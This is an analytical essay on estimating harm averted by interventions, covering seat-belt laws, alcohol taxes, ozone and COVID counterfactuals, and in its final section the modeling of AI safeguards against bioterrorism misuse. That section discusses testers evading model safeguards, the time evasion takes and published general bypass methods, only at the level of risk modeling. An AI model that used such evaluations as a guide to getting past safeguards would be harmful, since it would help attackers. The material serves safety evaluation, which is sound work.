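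Harvey and Durbin (1986), in *The effects of seat belt legislation on British road casualties*, analyzed monthly casualties with a structural time series model. Such a model lets the trend and the seasonal pattern drift gradually instead of fixing them for the whole period, and estimates the law's effect as a sudden change on top. The two statisticians also applied it to road users whom the law did not cover. Blakemore, in *Trial Goes Full Circle*, quotes these estimates from their report for the government:

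| Road users | Covered by the law | Change in number killed or seriously injured |
|---|---|---|
| Car drivers | Yes | −23% |
| Van drivers | Yes | −20% |
| Van passengers | Yes | −22% |
| Rear-seat car passengers | No | +3% |
| Pedestrians | No | −0.5% |
| Cyclists | No | +5% |

None of the last three changes was statistically significant. Better weather or safer roads should also have helped people in the back seat, so the flat comparison series rule out many other explanations.

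They are less useful for ruling out the effect of the 1983 drink-driving campaign, which came with new breath-testing machines, because a drunk driver who crashes alone appears only in the figures for drivers. Ivan Lawrence, a member of Parliament who opposed the law, said in the same debate that deaths had fallen by 23 percent between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m., while driver deaths at other times had fallen by only 3 percent. Seat belts work at any hour, so if those figures are right, the campaign probably accounts for much of the saving in lives.

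The law may also have affected the comparison groups. The government suggested in Hansard (1986) that some of the increases might be due to passengers moving from front to rear seats, which would shift casualties to the rear rather than prevent them. John Adams of University College London argued that belted drivers take more risks and endanger cyclists and pedestrians. The figures for deaths fit his argument better than those for injuries. According to the member of Parliament Gary Waller (1986), Harvey and Durbin accepted that deaths of cyclists in accidents with cars had risen by about 40 percent. There was no such increase in accidents with heavy goods vehicles, whose drivers the law did not cover. Harvey and Durbin could not fully explain why deaths and injuries behaved differently.

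The total number of lives saved is much less certain than the fall in front-seat injuries. Hansard (1985) records 656 fewer deaths of drivers and front-seat passengers in the first 20 months than in the corresponding period before, or about 390 fewer a year. After allowing for changes among other road users, the government claimed a net saving of at least 200 deaths and 7,000 serious injuries a year. A minister had predicted in 1977 that 1,000 lives would be saved.

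Adams later pointed out in *Seat belts* that total road deaths, excluding motorcyclists, stopped falling after the law and did not drop below their 1983 level until 1991. This is weak evidence against the law, because much else can change in eight years and the chart does not adjust for how far people drove.

### Lithuania's alcohol tax

On March 1, 2017, Lithuania more than doubled its excise taxes on beer and wine and raised the tax on spirits by 23 percent. Jiang, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *How to quantify deaths averted derived from interrupted time-series analyses*, estimated the number of adult deaths averted over the next year in four ways, all from the same death records:

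| Method | World Health Organization standard ages | Lithuania's own ages |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient from a model of the whole series | 1,687 (578 to 2,795) | 2,151 (340 to 3,962) |
| Forecast from the years before the tax | 1,036 (794 to 1,278) | 1,155 (729 to 1,582) |

The columns are age-standardized differently. An aging population has more deaths each year even if nothing becomes more dangerous, so researchers calculate a death rate for each age group and average the rates using a fixed set of weights. In the World Health Organization's standard population, 87 percent of adults are under 65, whereas 76 percent of Lithuania's adults were.

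Suppose the tax prevents 10 deaths per 100,000 adults under 65 and 60 per 100,000 older adults. Lithuania's age weights give 221 deaths averted per million adults, and the global weights give 163. The correct figure for Lithuania is 221, because it reflects the actual ages of the country's adults. The global weights are meant for comparing countries, and multiplying the rate they give by a country's population doesn't give the number of deaths averted there.

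The choice of method made a larger difference than the choice of ages. The model in the first row assumes that the tax lowered the death rate by a constant amount from March 2017 to the end of the data in 2019. That assumption looks doubtful. With Lithuania's own ages, the same model estimates that the tax cut men's monthly death rate by 14 per 100,000, and that an advertising ban and other new restrictions in January 2018 then raised it by 10. The second estimate is not statistically significant, but it is more likely that the tax had a smaller or fading effect than that the restrictions raised the death rate. Jiang and colleagues prefer the forecast with Lithuania's own ages, which gives 1,155 deaths averted.

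Its interval is probably too narrow, because Jiang and colleagues assumed that errors in different months were independent, which they acknowledged might be wrong. If errors in neighboring months had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would run from about 460 to 1,850.

The trend is also open to question. Lithuania's age-adjusted death rate fell by 10 percent between 2008 and 2012 and then changed little until 2016. If the earlier decline was about to resume, an estimate based on the forecast overstates the tax's effect. The study has no comparison group like Britain's rear-seat passengers, though it could have used deaths from causes that alcohol hardly affects.

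*Using Direct and Indirect Estimates for Alcohol-Attributable Mortality* (Rehm, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compares the figure of 1,155 with calculations based on changes in drinking and the known risks of alcohol, which gave totals at least 63 percent lower. Rehm and colleagues treat the time series as the gold standard and conclude that the assumed risks need revising. That may be right, since heavy drinking sessions seem to be especially dangerous to the heart in that region, but the gap could also mean that something besides the tax reduced deaths in 2017.

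### Tests of AI policy events

Abraham and colleagues looked for effects of policy in media reports of AI incidents. For self-driving cars, they tested 17 events: three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three deployment milestones. They compared the average number of incidents in the six months before and after each event, and expressed the difference in standard deviations. None of the changes was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests, and only 6 of the 17 went in the expected direction.

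This says little about whether the policies worked. The database averages 0.6 self-driving incidents a month, with a standard deviation of about 0.87. By Lehr's rule, two groups of six months can reliably reveal only a difference of

$$d = \frac{4 \times 0.87}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 1.4 \text{ incidents a month,}$$

which is more than twice the average. Starting from an average level, even a policy that ended all incidents would usually have failed the test.

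The windows also overlap. The six months after federal guidance on automated vehicles came out in September 2017 are nearly the same as the six months before Uber suspended testing in March 2018. Incidents were high in that half-year, which made the guidance appear to raise them by 1.97 standard deviations and the suspension appear to cut them by 0.68. The fatal Uber crash that led to the suspension happened in the same month and so gets the same estimate of −0.68, though nobody would conclude that the crash made the cars safer.

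Abraham and colleagues tested 22 policy events related to deepfakes, using three-month windows. They measured the number of incidents relative to what a model predicted from public attention and the popularity of deepfake software. This measure fell by 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok updated its policies in August 2020 (corrected p = 0.002). They conclude that early action by a platform worked, while broad measures such as the EU AI Act did not detectably reduce the risk.

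The TikTok result is much weaker than its p-value suggests, because the database then recorded only 0.2 or 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, and each window would typically contain one incident or none. Regression to the mean is not a concern, since the three months before the policy were about average. But incidents did not clearly fall. They averaged 0.2 a month up to June 2020 and 0.3 a month over the following 15 months, so the drop seems to come from a rise in the number the model predicted. The paper's own search for breaks in the series puts the start of the low period in July 2020, a month before the policy, and the paper labels that period "COVID-era suppression". With so few incidents, that date could easily be off by a month, but the pandemic is at least as plausible a cause as TikTok's policy.

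The same test showed a rise of 1.77 standard deviations after Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, a research contest, in December 2019. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the contest led people to discover more ways to misuse the technology. It seems more likely that this measure often swings by that much. They also grouped the policies into four waves, and risk rose significantly after the first two. They attribute those rises to an existing upward trend. That explanation is sensible, but comparing averages is just as unreliable when the result is a fall.

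The paper does call its before-and-after results descriptive, since other events can fall within the windows. A segmented regression would at least separate a policy's effect from the existing trend, and standard errors that allow for correlated months would give a more accurate p-value. Abraham and colleagues could also run a placebo test at each of the nearly 100 possible dates in the deepfake series to see how often falls as large as TikTok's occur without a policy.

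Better statistical methods can't make up for having only one incident every few months, though. The most convincing test would have reviewers count the deepfakes in random samples of TikTok videos from each month before and after August 2020. The same counts from a platform that did not change its rules would serve as a control, as rear-seat passengers did in Britain.

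## Simulating the world without the response

A before-and-after comparison extends the past record of harm, but some warnings come before much harm has been recorded. When governments agreed in 1987 to cut the chemicals that destroy ozone, no past trend in skin cancer could have shown what those chemicals would do by 2065. The agreement also protected the whole atmosphere, so there was no untreated place to use for comparison. In such cases, Y(0) has to come from a model of how the harm is caused. Researchers usually fit the model to what happened with the response in place, run it again without the response, and subtract to estimate the harm averted.

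*Anatomy of the first six months of COVID-19 vaccination campaign in Italy* fits an epidemic model to Italian data on deaths, movement, restrictions and vaccine doses, then runs the model with and without the vaccines. It estimates that vaccination averted 29,350 deaths between late December 2020 and early July 2021. Half of the simulated results lie between 16,454 and 42,826.

In symbols, the estimate is

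$$\hat{A} = M(\hat{\theta}, b_0, \text{no response}) - M(\hat{\theta}, b_1, \text{response}).$$

M is the harm the model calculates. θ stands for the parameters of the mechanism, such as how fast chlorine destroys ozone or how often an infection kills. b stands for everything else that affects the harm, especially what people do. The evaluator can use real-world data to estimate θ and b₁, what people did with the response in place, but has to assume b₀, what they would have done without it.

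### The ozone layer without a treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of this in 1974, and the Montreal Protocol followed thirteen years later. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated an atmosphere in which nobody regulated these chemicals. They used a NASA model that calculates chemistry, sunlight and winds together, and ran it to 2065 with production of CFCs and similar chemicals growing by 3 percent a year from 1974.

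By 2020 the simulated world has lost 17 percent of the ozone it had in 1980, and by 2065 it has lost 67 percent. The Antarctic ozone hole lasts all year and another one opens over the Arctic. At noon in midsummer, in the middle latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere, the UV index passes 30 by 2065, and fair skin burns in about 5 minutes instead of 15. (The real world had also lost some ozone by 2020, so the loss averted by then is somewhat less than 17 percent.)

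The model's chemistry is well tested. When Newman and colleagues ran it with actual emissions, it reproduced past ozone levels fairly well, though it slightly overestimated them. Its peak chlorine level in the upper stratosphere was 3.4 parts per billion, compared with about 3.6 in satellite data in 2006. Both showed a decline of 0.8 percent a year. A second, simpler model produced nearly the same ozone losses for the unregulated world after 2000.

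But all of those measurements come from a world with fairly little chlorine. Effective chlorine, a measure that also counts bromine, peaked at about 4.3 parts per billion around 2002. In the simulation it reaches 11.5 in 2020 and 29.6 in 2050. Global ozone falls roughly in proportion to effective chlorine throughout, which makes the extrapolation less worrying. Between 2052 and 2058, however, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics collapses to almost nothing. The air there cools enough to start the reactions that cause today's Antarctic ozone hole, and with less ozone to absorb sunlight, it cools further. We can be much less confident about the date of the collapse than about the reactions, because nobody has observed the tropics in that state.

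### What 3 percent a year assumes

The assumption about production is far less certain than the chemistry. Growth of 3 percent a year was modest by the standards of the time, since CFC production had been growing by 12 to 17 percent a year up to 1974. But the simulation continues that growth for 91 years while the UV index doubles, and people would surely have noticed and cut production at some point, even without a treaty.

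Slower growth changes the result a great deal. The 3 percent row below comes from the simulation. The other rows are a rough calculation, which assumes that chlorine takes about 80 years to leave the atmosphere and borrows the simulation's relation between chlorine and ozone:

| Yearly growth in production from 1974 | Production in 2065, relative to 1974 | Ozone lost by 2020 | Ozone lost by 2065 |
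|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 7% | 11% |
| 1% | 2.5 | 9% | 20% |
| 2% | 6 | 12% | 34% |
| 3% | 15 | 17% | 67% |

The world without regulation loses a lot of ozone in every row, so the conclusion that regulation averted serious damage is solid. The two-thirds figure is not solid, because it depends on decisions that people would have made decades later. Published scenarios also differ on when chlorine would have reached 9 parts per billion. The date is about 2019 in this simulation, 2002 in an earlier one with growth of about 7 percent, and about 2030 in another study.

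Newman and colleagues write that nobody can predict how high CFC levels would have gone, and they suggest that readers pick a chlorine level from the simulation and look up the corresponding ozone loss. This is a sensible way to publish a counterfactual because readers can replace the weakest assumption with their own.

Because of its start date, the simulation removes the warning of 1974 as well as the treaty of 1987. The result therefore estimates the harm averted by the whole response to Molina and Rowland, including anything that companies, consumers and governments did in the thirteen years before the treaty. To isolate the treaty's effect, an evaluator would have to start from actual production in 1987 and guess how it would have changed without an agreement.

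The climate estimates have the same weakness. CFCs are strong greenhouse gases, and Velders and colleagues, whose study supplied the emissions scenario, estimated that they would have added 0.8 to 1.6 watts of heating per square meter by 2010 if production had grown by 3 to 7 percent a year. The assumed growth rate alone can therefore double the estimate. A 2021 simulation by Young and colleagues in *Nature* also includes damage to plants. According to the environmental news site Mongabay, it found that without the Protocol, plants and soils could have stored up to 690 billion metric tons less carbon by the end of the century, causing up to 1°C of extra warming. This requires another extrapolation, because no forest has grown under that much ultraviolet light.

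### Epidemics, where small errors compound

In the ozone model, human behavior matters mainly through CFC production, and its effects take decades to build up, whereas in an epidemic behavior affects every round of infection. The reproduction number R is the average number of people each case infects. If R is 1.1, new infections grow about 7-fold over 20 rounds, or roughly 100 days. If R is 1.3, they grow 190-fold. So until immunity slows the spread, a model that is slightly wrong about how careful people would have been can be wrong about deaths by a factor of nearly 30.

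*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* shows how the effect of an earlier lockdown compounds. In its simulations of England's first wave, about 46,000 people die by June 1, 2020 with the lockdown on its actual date, about 12,000 if it starts one week earlier, and about 3,000 if it starts two weeks earlier. Each additional week divides deaths by 3.9, as expected if infections were doubling every three and a half days. If they had been doubling every five days, the first week would have cut deaths by 62 percent instead of 74. The model's total for the actual date is within 3 percent of the 45,130 deaths recorded, but that agreement doesn't test its estimates for the two earlier dates.

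The estimate of 3.1 million deaths averted in 11 European countries, the best known of this kind, comes from Seth Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial College London. It runs to early May 2020 and has an interval from 2.8 to 3.5 million. Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19*, set out the equation behind it:

$$R_t = R_0 \exp\left( -\sum_k \alpha_k I_{k,t} - \beta I^{*}_t \right)$$

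R₀ is the reproduction number at the start of the epidemic. Each I is 1 while a measure such as a school closure is in force and 0 otherwise, α is the effect of that measure, and β is an extra country-specific effect of the last measure introduced. R can fall only on a day when a government introduces a measure.

To simulate a world without interventions, the model sets every I to zero, and R stays at R₀. This assumes that nobody avoids crowded bars, even as hospitals fill. The 3.1 million deaths amount to more than 0.8 percent of the roughly 375 million people in the 11 countries, in about three months. Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, point out that R also falls as people become immune and as they change their behavior voluntarily. Voluntary caution could explain much of the fall in the spring of 2020,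 but immunity can explain little of it because few people had been infected.

The 3.1 million therefore includes the effect of private caution. According to *The coronavirus response*, the Belgian state nevertheless cited the paper in a legal case to argue that government policy had saved 120,000 lives in Belgium, about one Belgian in a hundred.

### Two models, the same deaths

Imperial College had a second model, in which R depends on how much people move around according to their phones. Chin and colleagues applied both models to the same European deaths. These are the estimates of R for some of the countries:

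| Country | Model of interventions, day before lockdown | Model of interventions, at lockdown | Model of movement, at lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.39 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Germany | 3.68 | 0.73 | 1.02 |
| Italy | 2.90 | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| Norway | 2.42 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Belgium | 4.30 | 0.90 | 4.83 |

In the model of interventions, British infections were growing rapidly until the lockdown stopped that growth overnight, while in the model of movement they had almost stopped growing by the time the lockdown began. Both models appear to match the daily deaths about equally well, but the model of movement fits better by formal measures. Belgium is an exception, because even the model of movement has the virus spreading fast there on the day of the lockdown.

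Chin and colleagues conclude that the claimed benefits of lockdown were grossly exaggerated. The table is good evidence that the deaths alone can't show how large an effect lockdowns had, but it doesn't show that the effect was small. Earlier measures had already reduced movement, but a lockdown may have kept R low for weeks after people would otherwise have started going out again. Chin and colleagues also describe the 3.1 million as deaths averted by lockdown, although Flaxman and colleagues, in the sentence quoted, credit interventions in general.

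Sweden, which had no lockdown, shows the same problem. Other researchers reran the published code and found that it attributes a 71 percent cut in R to Sweden's ban on public events, but a cut of less than 2 percent to the same kind of ban in the other ten countries. When they changed which Swedish measure counted as the last one, the large estimated effect moved to that measure. The choice is fairly arbitrary, because Sweden banned gatherings of more than 500 people on March 12 and of more than 50 on March 29, and either date could count as the start of the ban. The model seems to attribute most of the drop in R to whatever a government did last, which in the other ten countries was a lockdown.

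Flaxman and colleagues had conceded part of this in their paper, where they wrote that the measures came too close together to separate the effects of most of them, though they made an exception for lockdown. The Swedish result undermines that exception. It weakens the total of 3.1 million less, because the model attributes every fall in R to policy, however it divides the effect among the measures. The serious objection to the total is still that R would not have stayed at R₀ without the policies.

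### Did vaccines avert 20 million deaths or 2.5 million?

The estimates for COVID-19 vaccines differ even more. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) fitted an epidemic model to 185 countries and territories and ran it again without vaccines. Using officially reported deaths, the paper estimated that vaccines averted 14.4 million deaths in the year from December 8, 2020. Many countries record deaths poorly, so it also used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year, and estimated 19.8 million.

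Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2024), in *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination during 2020-2024*, estimated that vaccination saved 2.5 million lives up to October 2024. When a journal published the study the following summer, The Washington Times (2025) reported that this was about 17 million fewer than earlier estimates. That comparison understates the disagreement because it compares nearly four years with one. Ioannidis and colleagues estimate that 57 percent of the lives were saved after November 2021, when the Omicron variant took over. This leaves about 1.1 million for roughly the year that Watson and colleagues studied, so Watson and colleagues' estimate is 13 to 18 times as high.

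The smaller estimate comes from a simple product, calculated for each age group and added up:

$$\text{deaths averted} = N \times P \times F \times V$$

N is the number of people the vaccine could protect, P is the share of them who would have been infected without it, F is the share of infections that kill, and V is the vaccine's effectiveness against death. Ioannidis and colleagues set P at 20 percent and V at 75 percent for the period before Omicron.

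Some of the gap comes from indirect protection, since a vaccinated person is less likely to infect others and hospitals are less crowded. Watson and colleagues attribute 4.3 million of their 19.8 million to these effects, which the product leaves out. *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* shows that counting only direct protection gives a lower bound on the total, as long as vaccinating some people doesn't raise the risk for others. Without the indirect effects, Watson and colleagues' estimate is still 15.5 million, compared with 1.1 million from the product.

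The vaccine's effectiveness can't explain much of the rest, because even a perfect vaccine would raise the smaller figure by only a third. The share infected matters more, since assuming that everyone, rather than 20 percent, would have caught the virus before Omicron makes the figure five times as large. Both changes together give 7.2 million, still less than half of 15.5 million. The remaining factor of two must come mostly from the fatality rate and from how many people already had some immunity when they were vaccinated. Ioannidis and colleagues do think the earlier study assumed too high a fatality rate, especially for the elderly.

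Poor death records are not the main cause of the gap between the two studies' estimates. In high-income countries, where records are good, Watson and colleagues' lower estimate is 6.4 million deaths averted in one year, more than twice what Ioannidis and colleagues find for the whole world over four years.

Much of the disagreement is about behavior. Watson and colleagues inferred R for each country over time from its actual deaths, then kept the same R in the simulation without vaccines. But many rich countries lifted their restrictions in 2021 because people were vaccinated. In the simulation they lift them anyway, and an unprotected population goes back to restaurants and offices during the Delta wave. The estimated benefit of vaccines in New Zealand, which kept the virus out, is small because the simulation keeps the country's low transmission too. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that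 their results depend heavily on keeping R the same, and say they made no adjustment because nobody could predict how governments would have reacted.

Ioannidis and colleagues' 20 percent is closer to a world that stays cautious, but it is an assumption, and their first-year total looks too low. *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign* used another epidemic model and estimated that vaccination averted more than 1.5 million deaths in just 12 countries by mid-November 2021. A World Health Organization study, reported by the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP, found that vaccination directly saved at least 1.6 million lives in 34 European countries and territories by March 2023. About 40 percent of those, or some 640,000, were saved before Omicron, which would leave fewer than half a million of Ioannidis and colleagues' first-year total for the rest of the world.

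The two headline figures are best read as answers to different questions. Without vaccines, many millions more people would have died if everyone had lived as they did in 2021. There would have been fewer additional deaths if people had stayed at home for another year, but much of the vaccines' benefit would then have been the end of restrictions, which neither study counts.

### Clean air: simulated pollution and real hospital records

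An evaluator doesn't have to simulate every step. *Bayesian Causal Methods for Environmental Accountability Studies with Heterogeneous Effects* describes a chain from a pollution rule to emissions, air quality, what people breathe and their health, with different methods for each link. In *Causal inference and machine learning approaches for evaluation of the health impacts*, Nethery, Mealli and colleagues (2019) simulated the early links and used real data for the last one.

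Nethery and colleagues studied the 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act, which applied nationwide. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had already simulated the air of 2000 as it would have been if emission rules had stayed as they were in 1990 while the economy and population grew. For each zip code, the researchers took the simulated levels of fine particles and ozone and looked for other zip codes that actually had about those levels in 2000 and were similar in income, poverty, education and several other respects. They used the health of older people in those other zip codes as Y(0), drawing on the records of Medicare, the federal insurance program that covers nearly all Americans over 65.

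By this method's estimate, cleaner air averted about 50,000 hospital stays for heart and circulatory disease in 2000 and about 23,000 involving dementia, with similar numbers in 2001. The evidence that it prevented deaths was weak. Only one of the two main methods showed an effect, about 10,000 deaths averted in 2001, and its uncertainty interval barely excluded zero. Other research has found strong evidence that fine particles kill, so Nethery and colleagues suspect that zip-code data are too coarse to detect the effect on deaths.

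The method can use only pollution levels that people somewhere breathed. For 10,313 of the 28,155 zip codes, no place was both polluted enough and similar enough to serve as a comparison, so Nethery and colleagues dropped them from the total. These were 37 percent of the zip codes, but by the paper's averages they had 49 percent of the people, and the law had reduced their fine particles by more than twice as much as in the remaining zip codes. If each unit of particles did the same harm everywhere, the full benefit would be about three times the published estimate.

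The EPA's usual method keeps every place. It multiplies the change in pollution by an effect taken from earlier studies:

$$\Delta y = \pi_0 P \left( e^{\beta \Delta x} - 1 \right)$$

Here π₀ is the normal rate of the illness, P is the population, Δx is the reduction in pollution and β is the effect from the earlier studies. This method covers the most polluted places by assuming that β still holds there. Reporting both figures, as Nethery and colleagues suggest, makes sense because the difference between them shows how much of the benefit depends on extrapolation.

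Both methods depend on the simulated pollution levels. In 27 percent of the zip codes, the actual level of at least one of the two pollutants was higher than the level simulated without the law. Some of these increases may be real, but the actual and simulated figures came from different models, and a mismatch between those models probably explains part of the difference. Leaving those zip codes out barely changed the results. Nethery and colleagues also treat the simulated levels as exact, so their uncertainty intervals are too narrow.

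### Testing a world that never happened

As with synthetic controls, a close fit to past data is a weak test of a model. Both Imperial College models fit the data closely, but they implied different causes for the fall in deaths. A model with a separate R for every few weeks will match almost any series.

A forecast is harder to get right by accident, because the evaluator fixes the model and records its prediction before the outcome is known. In 1979, scientists predicted that adding 5.5 to 7 parts per billion of chlorine to the stratosphere would destroy 15 to 18 percent of the ozone. In Newman and colleagues' simulation thirty years later, a loss of that size took about 9 parts per billion of chlorine in total. The 1979 forecast slightly overestimated how much ozone the chlorine would destroy, but it was good for a forecast made before anyone had discovered the ozone hole.

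New data can also test an existing model. When Chin and colleagues added three countries to the model of interventions, the estimated average effect of a lockdown on R fell from 80 percent to 73. When they also extended the data to July, it fell to 64. An estimate that shrinks whenever data are added probably includes the effects of something else. Watson and colleagues report that in Iraq and Sudan, their model ran out of people to infect before it could match the deaths in the excess mortality figures. Either those figures were too high or the model's fatality rate was too low, and in either case its estimate for those countries is unreliable.

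Forecasts mostly test the model's mechanism. Testing its assumption about behavior requires people who went without the response, and the best evidence comes from places that acted late or not at all. An evaluator can fit the model to places that acted early, then compare its predictions for the late places with the harm that occurred there before they acted. For example, a model that assumes R stays at its starting value until a lockdown would predict far more deaths than occurred in Sweden, which did not lock down.

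The same place at an earlier date can also serve as a comparison. The world had no vaccines before December 2020, and Watson and colleagues' figures imply about 6.4 million excess deaths up to then. Their simulated year without vaccines has 31.4 million, nearly five times as many. Some of the increase is because Delta was more contagious and more dangerous than the original virus. For the rest to occur, people would have to be much less careful in the second year without a vaccine than they were in the first.

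When no such test is possible, the evaluator should vary the assumptions that matter most and publish the whole range. Ioannidis and colleagues estimated between 1.4 and 4.0 million deaths averted when they changed one input at a time, and between 1.0 and 6.0 million when they changed two together. Watson and colleagues' interval of 19.1 to 20.4 million is much narrower, but it holds behavior fixed, and switching from excess deaths to official ones moves the estimate by 5.4 million. Their code is public, so anyone could rerun it with Delta spreading among people as cautious as they were in late 2020, which would be more informative than the interval.

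## Modeling what an AI safeguard averts before any harm is seen

The simulations of ozone loss and epidemics started from measured harm. No such measurements exist for the gravest misuses of AI, such as helping someone start an epidemic. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, notes that no deliberate epidemic attack has yet occurred. If a company adds a safeguard meant to stop its chatbot from helping attackers, there will probably be no attacks afterward, whether or not the safeguard works.

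Righetti estimates the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by an individual or a very small group at 0.15 percent. The chance rises to 1.05 percent in a scenario where AI without added safeguards can coach novices through the laboratory work and the planning. The chance of a decade without such an epidemic is 98.5 percent at the lower risk and 90 percent at the higher one. A decade without one would therefore do little to show which risk is right, so the evaluator has to estimate both from their components.

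### From testing a safeguard to estimating risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate, before any harm is seen, how much harm an AI safeguard averts. A hypothetical AI company first asks testers to get harmful answers past its safeguards and records how long this takes. An "uplift model" then converts this time into an estimate of risk. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the model as the link between a safeguard's technical performance and the overall risk.

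The model treats an assistant's help as a saving of time. An attacker's chance of success, p(t), grows with the time t they put in, and many give up early. If a people make an attempt each year, f(t) describes how long they keep going, and D is the average damage from a success, the expected harm per year is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt.$$

The company calculates R for three cases: no assistant, an assistant without safeguards, and an assistant with them. Experts estimate p(t) for the first case, and tests of the assistant's abilities help them estimate it for the second. (The paper's formula for the first case prints the curve for the second, evidently by mistake.) The third curve is a stretched version of the second:

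$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q).$$

Here r is the number of requests so far, Q is the number per day, and E(r) is the time it takes to get r answers past the safeguards. Suppose an attacker needs 90 days of help, and evading the safeguards takes another 90. On day 180 the attacker has the same chance of success they would have had on day 90 without safeguards, and many attackers would have quit by then.

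The model's final output is

$$U = R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}},$$

the risk that the assistant still adds with its safeguards on. A company needs this number to decide whether to release the assistant. The harm that the safeguards avert is a different quantity:

$$A = R_{\text{pre}} - R_{\text{post}}.$$

The risk that the safeguards avert and the risk that remains, U, add up to the risk that the assistant would add without safeguards. U could be small because the safeguards avert a great deal, or because the assistant was never much use to attackers and the safeguards avert almost nothing.

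The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. The figure rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell to 0.4 percent if AI models also had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory. Together, the two measures would avert 0.85 percentage points of the added risk (A) and leave 0.1 (U). The experts forecast the effect of both measures combined, so the survey can't show how much of the 0.85 comes from the AI safeguards.

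Clymer and colleagues recommend cautious inputs, which are better suited to estimating the remaining risk than the averted harm. A company that wants to be sure the remaining risk is low should overestimate the number of attackers and underestimate the time that evasion takes. But overestimating attackers inflates the estimate of averted harm, while underestimating evasion time shrinks it, so the evaluator can't tell whether the result is too high or too low. Best guesses with ranges are better for estimating averted harm.

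### A worked example

Suppose that five people a year begin a serious attempt to cause an epidemic, meaning that they spend at least a month on it. Righetti's central inputs imply about this many worldwide if AI makes success look more likely. Of people who spend a month, Righetti estimates that 32 percent persist for three months, 16 percent for six and 8 percent for twelve. To keep the arithmetic simple, let an attempt have no chance until the attacker has put in the necessary time, and a 0.5 percent chance of causing an epidemic after that. An epidemic kills 2.5 million people, which is Righetti's central figure. The 0.5 percent and the times in this table are invented:

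| Case | Time needed | Share who persist | Chance of an epidemic per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 12 months | 8% | 0.2% | 5,000 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 3 months | 32% | 0.8% | 20,000 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 6 months | 16% | 0.4% | 10,000 |

The safeguards avert 10,000 expected deaths a year, while U is 5,000. Changing one input at a time gives:

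| Input | Central value | Range | Deaths averted per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who begin an attempt each year | 5 | 0.5 to 50 | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Share who persist for 3 months, and for 6 | 32%, 16% | 20%, 7% to 60%, 40% | 8,100 to 12,500 |
| Chance of success after persisting | 0.5% | 0.05% to 2% | 1,000 to 40,000 |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 0.1 to 10 million | 400 to 40,000 |
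| Time that the safeguards add | 3 months | 2 weeks to 9 months | 2,900 to 15,000 |

The ranges for attackers, persistence and deaths follow Righetti's 90 percent ranges. The range for success is proportionally as wide as Righetti's range for how often science graduates could make a virus in a laboratory. If all five inputs vary independently, the combined range is very roughly 100 to 200,000 deaths averted a year. The only input the company can measure by testing the safeguards is the time they add, which accounts for little of this uncertainty.

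Expected harm grows even more when inputs rise together. In Righetti's model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' success rate rises to 10 percent, and below 33,000 if only the share of graduates who try rises to one in a million. If both rise to these levels, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

The uplift model holds the number of attempts fixed, but people may be more likely to try if they expect to succeed. If the safeguards also reduced the number of attackers from five to three, they would avert 14,000 deaths instead of 10,000. Attackers might also switch to another company's assistant. If half of them found one that was just as capable and had no safeguards, the number of deaths averted would fall from 10,000 to 5,000.

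The safeguards also can't avert more than the 15,000 deaths that the assistant would have added, apart from any averted by wasting the attacker's time. Taken literally, the stretched curve lets very strong safeguards push the risk below what it would be with no assistant, because the attacker never stops trying to evade them. A real attacker could give up on the assistant and work without it.

The added time can also disappear suddenly if someone publishes a general method for defeating the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues simulated this with example inputs, and the risk took three months to cross the company's limit because attacks take time. In that simulation, a company that repaired its safeguards within a month would keep most of the benefit. A month would be far too slow for misuse that takes only a few days.

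### How much do the models help?

The best evidence for any link in this chain comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus.

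Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The counts imply that the models' effect on the completion rate was between a fall of about 10 percentage points and a rise of about 7.

Some results suggested that the models helped. In the cell-culture task, 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues afterward added an analysis that pooled the tasks. They estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

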